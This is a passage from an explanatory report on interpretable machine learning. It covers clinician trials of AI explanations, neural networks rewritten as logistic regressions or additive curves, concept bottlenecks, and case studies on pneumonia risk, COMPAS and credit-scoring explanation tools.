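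*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest such trial here. According to *The Hospitalist*, a medical news publication, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases without AI predictions provided a baseline. Some of the later predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

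With the standard model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from the baseline. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4 points include the benefit of the prediction itself, so they don't show how much the explanations contributed. The result for the biased model is more informative, because explanations are supposed to help people overrule bad advice. The clinicians were judging written cases, though, and might be more careful with real patients.

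Other medical studies compare a model's predictions alone with the same predictions plus explanations. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map added. Two more tested a melanoma classifier with explanations intended to resemble a dermatologist's: *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, which also tracked eye movements.

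| Task | Accuracy without AI | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% (not a significant gain) |
| Melanoma, earlier study | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant gain (p = 0.34) |
| Melanoma, later study | Not compared | 79.9% | 82.7% (p = 0.013) |

In the two studies that measured unaided accuracy, nearly all the improvement came from the prediction. The map added 0.8 percentage points to the neurosurgeons' accuracy, or about one more correct answer in every 125 scans. They always saw the map last, so that gain would include any benefit from looking again. In the earlier melanoma study, explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

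The later melanoma study is the best evidence among these experiments that an explanation can improve decisions, but the effect varied a lot between people. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 stayed the same.

The systematic review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight randomly assigned 118 people to see explanations from LIME, explanations from another saliency method, or counterfactuals (altered images that get a different answer from the model). The counterfactual group scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and the researchers measured these outcomes with questionnaires. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's questionnaire ratings didn't indicate how well they could predict a model's output.

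## Networks that can be read as logistic regressions or sums of curves

In the survey of data scientists, those who used an additive model's curves were reading the model itself. Researchers have tried to make neural networks directly readable too. Some rewrite a trained network as a set of logistic regressions. Others build a network that adds up one curve per input variable, or one that must label what is in its input before a logistic regression produces the answer.

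### Rewriting a network as logistic regressions

Take a classifier with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$\text{log-odds} = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

For any particular input, some units are on and the rest output zero. Call the set of units that are on $A$. Dropping the others and collecting the terms for each input gives

$$\text{log-odds} = \Bigl(c + \sum_{j \in A} v_j b_j\Bigr) + \sum_i \Bigl(\sum_{j \in A} v_j w_{ji}\Bigr) x_i.$$

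This is a logistic regression whose coefficient for input $i$ is $\sum_{j \in A} v_j w_{ji}$. The same coefficients apply to every input that switches on the same units. Those inputs form a patch with flat sides, because each unit switches where $w_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$. In a deeper network, the first layer's outputs are linear within a patch, so the same argument applies to the second layer. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove this for any number of layers in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*.

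The rewriting also shows how far each set of coefficients applies, since they stay the same until a unit switches on or off. The fraud applicant's radius of 0.57 is the distance from (0.9, 0.1) to the line $x_1 = x_2$, where a unit switches, or $0.8/\sqrt{2}$.

The problem is the number of patches. Ten units have 1,024 on/off combinations, though many of them may never occur. (With two inputs, ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 pieces.) In practice, researchers run the training data through the network and count only the patches that contain at least one case. Chu and colleagues did this for small networks that sorted pictures of clothes. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, by Agus Sudjianto and four colleagues, did it for a mixture of artificial and real tables:

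| Data | Training cases | Hidden units | Patches in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats and pullovers | 8,000 | 10 | 23 |
| Home loans | about 6,600 | 10 | 62 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 8,000 | 10 | 78 |
| Boston house prices | about 400 | 40 | 155 |
| Two circles (artificial) | 1,600 | 160 | 530 |
| FICO credit data | about 7,900 | 160 | 7,423 |

The network trained on the FICO data used almost as many logistic regressions as there were applicants. In 98.2% of its patches, there was only one applicant or every applicant had the same outcome. Nobody could fit a sensible logistic regression to such data, so the coefficients in those patches come from weights the network learned mostly from applicants in other patches. Sudjianto and colleagues call the reliability of these coefficients questionable.

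The list also has far more parameters than the network. Its 7,423 logistic regressions, each with 35 inputs, have about 267,000 coefficients and intercepts in total, while the network has about 6,400 weights and biases. To use the list, a reader has to find an applicant's patch by checking 160 conditions, each of which can involve all the inputs. The coefficients for that patch may stop applying after a small change in the applicant's inputs, and a new applicant may fall in a patch that isn't on the list. An ordinary logistic regression uses the same 35 coefficients for every applicant.

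### Merging the patches

Many patches are near-duplicates. On the home-loan data, Sudjianto and colleagues applied the largest patch's logistic regression to all the loans. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the whole network. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the two circles, where one class of points surrounds the other, the largest patch's regression had an AUC of about 0.50 when applied to all the points.

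This suggests merging. Their program groups neighbouring patches with similar coefficients, absorbs groups that are too small and fits a new linear or logistic regression to the data in each group. These are averages over 100 repetitions on test data:

| Data | Measure | Network | After merging | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave (artificial) | Squared error | 0.049 | 0.072 | 10.3 |
| Two circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
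| Boston house prices | Squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

On the home loans, 62 patches became three groups, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group held 85% of the loans. In a smaller group, where most borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

Merging did not hurt performance on the credit data because the network had hardly improved on a logistic regression. In one run, a single group remained, and Sudjianto and colleagues concluded that a logistic regression was enough for that dataset. Merging hurt performance most on the wave and the circles, which no single linear model can fit. The method is therefore better at showing that a network was unnecessary than at interpreting one that was needed. The merged regressions are also fitted to the true outcomes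 rather than to the network's outputs, so they replace the network instead of describing it exactly.

Restricting the network during training may work better than simplifying it afterwards. When Chu and colleagues pushed the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, the network for telling boots from bags used three patches instead of 78 and was still right 99.9% of the time. For coats and pullovers, the number of patches fell only from 23 to 18 and accuracy stayed at about 87%, but the coefficients changed from a clutter of pixels into recognisable collars and shoulders.

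### One curve for each input

A neural additive model restricts the network much further. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give every input a small network of its own and add up the results:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The small networks train together, but each takes only its own input, so a plot of each $f_i$ shows that input's full effect on the score.

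The reader finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis and notes the height of the curve there. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so a height of +0.3 means that this value adds 0.3 to the log-odds compared with the average applicant. For example, in a model that predicts repayment, the curve for credit history might be at −0.4 after two years and +0.3 after ten. Going from two years to ten then adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which doubles the odds of repayment, whatever the other inputs are. The reader still has to convert log-odds into probabilities, as with logistic regression.

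Agarwal and colleagues compared these models with others on four datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models built from decision trees, and XGBoost is a program for building unrestricted boosted trees, which correct one another's errors. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower is better in the last two:

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
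|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.34 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.49 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.51 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.35 |
| Ordinary network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.32 |

On the intensive-care data, replacing straight lines with curves achieved almost all of the improvement that an ordinary network did. On card fraud, there was little to gain. On house prices, however, the additive model's error was 14% higher than the ordinary network's. Location probably explains a good part of this difference. The longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it has to raise the predicted price of every house due north or south of each city by the same amount, and the latitude curve can only partly correct for that.

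Larger comparisons give broadly similar results. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), found that networks tended to outperform additive models on bigger datasets and with more inputs, but their advantage had shrunk over the years and was modest for many tables. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline-based additive model on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 models. However, that model also had a term for every pair of inputs, and the version without pairs did less well in their trials.

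The additive structure may also help when new cases differ from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a connected region from the middle of each of 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the removed part. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, another boosted-tree program (p = 0.006). This makes sense because the training data can lack a combination of inputs but still include each input's value in other cases. The experiment did not test cases outside the overall range of the data.

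### Where the curves mislead

The curves describe the model exactly, but other curves may fit the data equally well. Agarwal and colleagues found that small ReLU networks smooth over jumps, so they invented a unit that computes $f(e^{w}(x - b))$, where a modest weight of $w = 4$ gives a slope of about 55. On the intensive-care data, models with the new unit had much jumpier curves than models with ordinary units, but both had an AUC of about 0.83. Someone who reads a jump in the bilirubin curve as a medical threshold is therefore relying partly on the choice of unit. Agarwal and colleagues believe the jumps are real, and they had a doctor review the curves. They also train several copies of the model and plot their curves together, which at least shows where the curves differ.

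Correlated inputs make this worse. Suppose everyone in the data started work at 20, so that years of experience are always age minus 20, and the log-odds rise by 0.05 per year of age. A model could give age a slope of 0.05 and experience a slope of zero, or age a slope of 0.15 and experience a slope of −0.10. Both models predict the same for everyone, but a reader of the second would think that age matters three times as much and that experience lowers the odds. A logistic regression has this problem with slopes. In an additive network it affects whole curves, because the model can add any shape to the curve for age and subtract it from the curve for experience without changing its predictions. Real inputs are seldom this strongly correlated, but the more closely they move together, the harder it is to tell from the data how to divide the effect between them.

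Sums of curves also can't represent interactions between inputs. The best sum of two curves explained only 20% of the variation in the fraud network's log-odds, because that network's output depends on how its two inputs compare. The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. With 35 inputs there are 595 possible pairs, so most designs for readable models keep only a few.

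Even one pair makes the single curves ambiguous. If the score is $x_1x_2$, a program can report two flat curves and a heat map of $x_1x_2$. But since

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac14 + \bigl(x_1 - \tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(x_2 - \tfrac12\bigr),$$

it can also report two rising lines and a different heat map. The predictions are identical. A person who looks only at the curve for $x_1$ will conclude in one case that it has no effect and in the other that it raises the score, so the curve means little until the program states how it splits shared effects.

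### Provable explanations for additive networks

Exact questions about an additive network are also easier to answer. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for a decision's minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision as long as the other inputs stay within a chosen distance of their current values.

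Suppose an applicant's score is 1.0, anything below 0 means rejection, and any input not held fixed can move a little. Those movements could lower the four curves by at most 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If all four fell that far, the score would drop by 1.7 and the lender would reject the applicant. Holding the first input fixed leaves a possible drop of 0.9, which isn't enough for a rejection, so that input alone is a sufficient explanation. As with a linear classifier, choosing the inputs with the largest drops first always gives the smallest set of inputs, because the drops add up.

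The standard method for ordinary networks starts with every input fixed and tries to release them one by one. If it releases the 0.8 input first, it can no longer release the 0.5 or the 0.3. It ends up with two fixed inputs and cannot detect that one would have been enough.

The algorithm for additive networks has two stages. First, it uses a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to tighten the bounds on how far each curve can fall until it can rank the inputs. Then it finds how many of the top-ranked inputs it needs by repeatedly halving the range of possible numbers. With 32 inputs, the second stage takes about five checks of the full model, compared with 32 checks when inputs are released one by one. In an ordinary network, a search for the smallest set may have to go through more than four billion sets.

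These are the average results, with the range for the one-by-one method covering two different orders of release:

| Data | Inputs in explanation | Same, one by one | Seconds | Same, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3–16.6 | 36 | 635–637 |
| Card fraud | 3.8 | 3.8–12.4 | 133 | 408–474 |
| FICO credit data | 5.6 | 9.5–15.6 | 318 | 146–250 |

The new algorithm was about 18 times faster on the breast cancer data but slower on the credit data. Both methods explained the same additive networks, so these times don't show how much longer it would take to explain an ordinary network. The argument that additive networks are much faster to explain than ordinary ones rests on the number of checks required. Each check could still be slow, because Bassan and colleagues proved earlier that even finding the lowest output of a one-input network can be hard in the worst case.

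People normally read an additive network from plots, which a program draws by sampling points along each curve. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested whether sampling is good enough by replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting explanations on the fraud data and 25% on the credit data. Some of the others may be correct, because verifiers have time limits and rounding tolerances, but a plot doesn't guarantee that they are.

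Most of this advantage disappears once inputs can interact. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set then becomes as hard as for an ordinary network, even if each term involves at most a fixed number of inputs. When terms share an input, their worst-case drops can no longer simply be added. Suppose one term is −2 when the shared input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another is 3 when the input is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so changing the input has no effect, but adding the worst case for each term gives −4.

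They offer two ways around this. A program can use the pessimistic sum, which makes its explanations always valid but sometimes larger than necessary. Or the designer can let inputs interact only within small separate groups, so the program can treat each group as a single input and find the smallest set exactly. On the FICO data, the grouped model's explanations used an average of 21% of the inputs, compared with 55% to 62% for the one-by-one method, and took about a quarter of the time.

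Restricting the interactions to groups seems to hurt performance very little. Across nine datasets, the grouped models matched or beat the models with every possible pair on seven. They were about one percentage point worse on California house prices and slightly worse on bicycle rentals. On the rentals, allowing terms with up to four inputs raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% but made it much harder for the program to finish.

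### Concept bottlenecks

Agarwal and colleagues note that an additive model is readable only if its inputs are. A curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray is exact and tells a doctor nothing. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by splitting the network in two. The first part looks at the image and gives a number between 0 and 1 for each of several named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "narrowed joint". The second part is a logistic regression on those numbers:

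$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \hat c_1(x) + \dots + \beta_k \hat c_k(x).$$

A doctor can read the coefficients, see which concepts led to a diagnosis of arthritis, and correct a concept the network got wrong to check how the diagnosis changes. Somebody has to label the concepts in the training images first, which can be expensive.

The weak point is that $\hat c$ is a number and not a yes or no, so it can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage. Imagine a network that has to tell apart two species of bird, both with black wings, and whose only concept is "black wings". If it outputs 0.98 for one species and 0.92 for the other, the concept is right every time, since both numbers round to yes. But the logistic regression can compute

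$$\text{log-odds} = 200\,(\hat c - 0.95),$$

which is +6 for the first species and −6 for the second, or probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002. The model appears to identify birds by a feature they share. In fact it reads the species from the second decimal place, and what the network looked at to choose that decimal is as hidden as ever.

Training both parts together encourages this, because leaking the answer reduces the network's error. Training the concept part first removes that pressure, but its confidence in a concept may still correlate by chance with the answer. Correcting a concept's value can reveal the problem. If someone changes 0.92 to 1 for the second bird, which does have black wings, the log-odds jump to +10 and the model predicts the wrong species. When a true correction makes the answer worse, it suggests that the number represented something other than the concept.

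Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes any information carried in the decimals. But $k$ concepts then allow at most $2^k$ different predictions, and birds with the same concepts always get the same prediction, so accuracy falls if the list of concepts is incomplete. Rounding also doesn't show that the network detects a concept for the right reason. The network that estimated bone age from a planted hospital tag could just as easily have learned to predict "bone spurs" from one.

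### Tables, images and text

Additive networks do best on tables with a few dozen named inputs, where each column means the same thing in every row. Images and text don't have such columns. In the clothing pictures, though, each item is centered and similar in size, so a given pixel usually shows the same part of it. A logistic regression on the pixels distinguished boots from bags with 99.7% accuracy. For coats and pullovers, its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 86.8% for the network. If the boots could appear anywhere in the frame, the same pixel would show a heel in one picture and background in the next, and no curve for that pixel could fit both. When pixels are only black or white, curves don't improve on logistic regression, because each pixel has just two possible values and a straight line can pass through any two points.

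Additive models have the same problem with combinations of words in text. Suppose one scores reviews by which words they contain. Its scores for "good" and "not bad" add up to the same total as its scores for "not good" and "bad", because each pair of phrases uses the same three words. The model therefore can't make the first two positive and the last two negative. Adding a term for "not" together with "good" would fix this example, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and the sentiment of a longer sentence can depend on a combination of more than two words.

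For photographs and scans, a concept bottleneck is more promising than an additive network if experts agree on the concepts and the list covers what the diagnosis depends on. An ordinary network still predicts the concepts from the image, and only the step after that is readable. Exact unwrapping works on both pixels and tables, but it is most useful for a small network with few patches, when someone needs to know exactly which inputs a set of coefficients applies to.

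## Evidence from medicine, criminal justice and lending

Much of the debate over readable models and explained black boxes draws on a few real cases. A case can show that something went wrong or right at least once, but not how often that happens, because people retell the striking cases and forget the others.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compares eight methods, each trained on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested on 4,352 others. About one patient in ten had died.

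*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the data from the 1997 comparison, the network's lead was only about 0.02. The larger gap probably comes from a smaller dataset, described in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That dataset had 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing, and the models predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

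The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression. A third method, a program that learns rules, had changed their minds. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples of its output, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". On one of the datasets, the program learned the rule that having asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

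Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A doctor who sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

Ambrosino and colleagues had recognized the general danger. All their data came from people in hospital, so they had to assume that patients who did well there would also do well at home. Testing the model on more hospital patients can't check that assumption. One of their rule sets classified 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and only 15 of those (1%) died, but that rate doesn't show how many would have died without hospital care.

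The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could fix that by changing the asthma coefficient to zero or a positive number. They could have repaired the network too, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got extra care, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

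Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the data from the 1997 comparison, with one term for each of 46 inputs and heat maps for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which the network had beaten by only slightly more. The model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the same of heart disease. He believes the old network had also learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns, but nobody suspected it because the rule-based model hadn't. Inspecting one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned, even when both are trained on the same data.

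The curves also exposed a problem with the data. The model treated all heart rates from 40 to 120 the same, and when Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

The asthma curve may or may not be a mistake, depending on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A perfectly faithful explanation would show only that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and the reader would need medical knowledge to see the danger. The repair is also partly guesswork, because the data can't show how high the risk would be without intensive care. Deleting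 the asthma curve may not be enough, since wheezing is also an input and could carry some of the same effect.

This case is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern that accuracy figures don't reveal. It is weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation, because the researchers didn't have today's tools. With 46 inputs, they could have switched asthma on and off in each patient's record and compared the network's outputs, which would probably have revealed the problem. Showing that they had found every such problem would have been harder, because the effect of asthma on a network's output can depend on the other 45 inputs.

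### COMPAS and the role of age

COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and later criminal records of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Its article *Machine Bias* argued that the score was biased against black defendants.

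As part of its analysis of COMPAS scores, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as medium or high risk rather than low, using the defendant's race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether they went on to reoffend. This was in effect a global surrogate for COMPAS, although ProPublica didn't call it one. The coefficient for being black was about 0.48, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

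The 45% figure applies to only one kind of defendant, for the same reason that one coefficient meant different things for Alice and Bob. The regression gave an 18% chance of a higher score to a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and didn't reoffend. It gave a black man with the same record a 26% chance, which is 45% higher. If the white man's chance had been 60%, the same coefficient would have made the black man's 71%, which is only 18% higher.

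The main dispute is about age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica made assumptions about age that don't match the data. ProPublica's regression put everyone from 25 to 45 in a single band. Suppose the secret formula doesn't use race and gives a high score to everyone in that band who is under 30. If 40% of the black defendants in the band and 25% of the white ones are under 30, the same percentages will get high scores. The regression doesn't account for age differences within the band, so it will attribute the gap to race.

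To see how COMPAS treats age, Rudin, Wang and Coker looked at the lowest scores given to people of each age. These fell steeply among young adults and then levelled off, although the company behind COMPAS had described the effect as linear. After subtracting this curve from the scores, they found little sign that race was needed to explain the rest. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

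ProPublica's defenders have two good replies. First, its best-known finding doesn't use the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of the white ones. These percentages come from simple counts, so they hold whether the formula uses race, age or something else. They don't settle whether the score is fair, because different measures of fairness can conflict. Second, the reconstruction by Rudin, Wang and Coker is itself a surrogate. They didn't have most of the answers that go into the score, so they could show that a formula without race is consistent with the data, but not that COMPAS uses one.

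So the error rates are good evidence about the effects of COMPAS, but neither they nor the regression is good evidence about how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar point with an imaginary explanation, "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which could match a model's predictions fairly well even if the model used only age and criminal history.

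COMPAS is also an unusual black box. Rudin writes that experts designed it by hand rather than with a machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. Typing errors in the inputs seem to be common, and a defendant who can't see the formula will find it hard to show that an error changed the score. Publishing the formula would solve that problem and make both surrogates unnecessary, but publishing a neural network that is too complicated to follow would not make it interpretable.

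COMPAS's secret formula predicted recidivism no better than a simple model on the Broward County data, which weakens the case for the formula. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS, which can draw on 137 pieces of information, was correct for 65.4% of defendants. A logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was correct for 66.8%. Neither model was very accurate, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%.

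Rudin describes an even simpler model for the same county, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from the data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rule-based model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can argue about whether it should.

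One county's data can't show that simple models do as well everywhere, but Rudin cites other studies in which different methods predicted reoffending about equally well. This is probably because the available records contain limited information about what people will do, and two or three inputs capture most of it.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO and several universities held a competition in which contestants were supposed to train a black-box model on credit data and then explain it. The data described people with home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs such as the number of months since a borrower first took out credit. About half the borrowers were creditworthy, so guessing would be right about half the time.

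*Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, an MIT master's thesis (Mishra, 2018), illustrates the expected approach. Mishra's best network had just seven hidden units, in layers of three, two and two, and an average test accuracy of 74.7%. Making it deeper didn't help. He used LIME to find changes that would turn a rejection into an approval. Some of these changes worked mathematically but were no practical use to a borrower, so he had to add knowledge about credit by hand. The altered copies that LIME generates also broke logical constraints between the inputs. His modified version of LIME reduced these violations but didn't eliminate them.

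A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. It grouped related inputs, calculated a risk score for each group and combined these scores into a prediction, so a borrower could see which part of their record had counted against them. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin report that deep networks and readable models differed in accuracy on these data by less than one percentage point, a gap that could be due to chance. FICO gave the team a special recognition award.

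This fits with Sudjianto and colleagues' finding that one or two logistic regressions could replace their network on FICO's credit data. The black box that contestants were supposed to explain therefore had little or no advantage to justify the effort of explaining it.

That conclusion probably extends to other tables in which experts have already turned raw records into a few dozen meaningful inputs. It doesn't extend to photographs or text, where the network has to build such inputs itself. The 90-dataset benchmark showed that it doesn't hold for all tables either. We also can't judge from the competition whether the other contestants' explanations were faithful, because there was no known correct explanation to compare them with.

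### Commercial explanation tools on credit models

American lenders must state their main reasons for rejecting an applicant, so software companies sell tools that extract reasons from black-box models. FinRegLab (2022), a non-profit research organisation, tested such tools with researchers from Stanford. In the updated report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) said they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of this kind.

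They trained four models to predict credit-card default, using the credit records of several hundred thousand Americans:

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 652 | 0.871 |

The black boxes were clearly ahead here, unlike in the FICO challenge. But they had many more inputs, and the network did worse than logistic regression when both used the same 44 inputs. Some of the companies submitted models of their own, including one that used only 20 inputs and a proprietary method meant to be easier to interpret. The report doesn't identify which result belongs to which model, but the lowest AUC among them was 0.844, so the 20-input model did better than the logistic regression. At least part of the black boxes' lead therefore doesn't require hundreds of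 inputs.

For the main test, each tool had to name the four inputs that did most to get an applicant rejected, for 3,000 rejected applicants. Blattner and colleagues didn't know the right answers, so they checked the tools in two indirect ways:

- They found other applicants with similar values for the four inputs. If those inputs really drove the rejection, the model should have rejected most of these people too.
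- They improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell, compared with improving four random inputs or four that were closely correlated with the named ones.

The comparison with correlated inputs is important because the check on similar applicants can't detect when a tool attributes a decision to an applicant's district even though the model uses only income.

Some tools passed both checks on simple and complex models, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. The successful tools all used SHAP and chose the four inputs with the largest positive values, which raised the predicted risk most. The rest used LIME or ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values regardless of sign, and they did well on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a flaw because a long credit history could rank first for counting strongly in the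 applicant's favour. Two lenders could therefore both use SHAP and give explanations of very different quality.

The successful tools often identified somewhat different inputs for the same applicant. Most of these disagreements disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. "Late mortgage payments" may be enough detail for a rejected applicant, but it is less helpful to a developer trying to find out why the model treats 60 days differently from 90.

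Even the best explanations didn't give people a reliable way to get approved. The companies also had to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that an applicant could make within a year. For the complex models, these changes often didn't reverse the decision, because each of the hundreds of inputs had little influence. The tools did better on the simple models. Blattner and colleagues don't regard this as an argument against complex models, because a simple model may leave out some of the ways a person could actually become a better risk. Still, an applicant has to be approved by the model the lender uses, and four reasons cover less of a model with 652 inputs than of one with 44.

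The results on discrimination were similar. Some tools correctly identified inputs that accounted for much of the gap in predicted risk between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones. But when Blattner and colleagues dropped those inputs, the gap hardly shrank and the predictions got noticeably worse. Training methods that took the gap into account gave much better combinations of fairness and accuracy.

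These results come from models less refined than the ones lenders use. The researchers also had to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so they couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns technical inputs into the reasons printed in a rejection letter. They kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender that bought one of these tools can't tell from the report whether it is among those that did no better than chance.

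## What counts as an adequate justification of a prediction

The tests of commercial credit tools checked whether each tool named the inputs that drove a rejection. An applicant could accept that a tool had named them correctly and still ask why they should count against her. An explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, while a justification gives a reason to think the decision is a good one and doesn't have to describe the process behind it. *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) surveys both, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts its distinction.

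Suppose a lender's logistic regression adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default for each recent default in an applicant's file. One applicant's file shows two, which add 1.6, and the lender refuses the loan. This arithmetic explains exactly how the two defaults affected the prediction, but both belong to someone else with the same name, so nobody has a good reason to believe the prediction.

Suppose a network flags lung scans for cancer, and in a careful trial, biopsies confirmed cancer in 900 of the 1,000 patients it flagged. If it then flags a similar patient, the doctor has good reason to believe that the patient has cancer, even without knowing how the network processes scans.

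A reason to believe a prediction also isn't always enough to decide what to do about it. Say a lender earns \$1,000 when a borrower repays and loses \$10,000 when a borrower defaults. With a default risk of $p$, it breaks even when

$$1{,}000\,(1-p) = 10{,}000\,p,$$

which gives $p = 1/11$, or about 9%. An applicant with a risk of 10% will probably repay, but the lender would lose an average of \$100 on each such loan. The refusal therefore depends on the lender's costs as well as the model. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that telling applicants their income is below the required threshold may not convince them, because they don't know who chose the threshold or why. In another of their examples, the lender cites a credit policy, based on national regulation, that forbids loans above a certain ratio of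 debt to income. The applicant can then argue about the policy, for instance by saying that a new permanent job should count.

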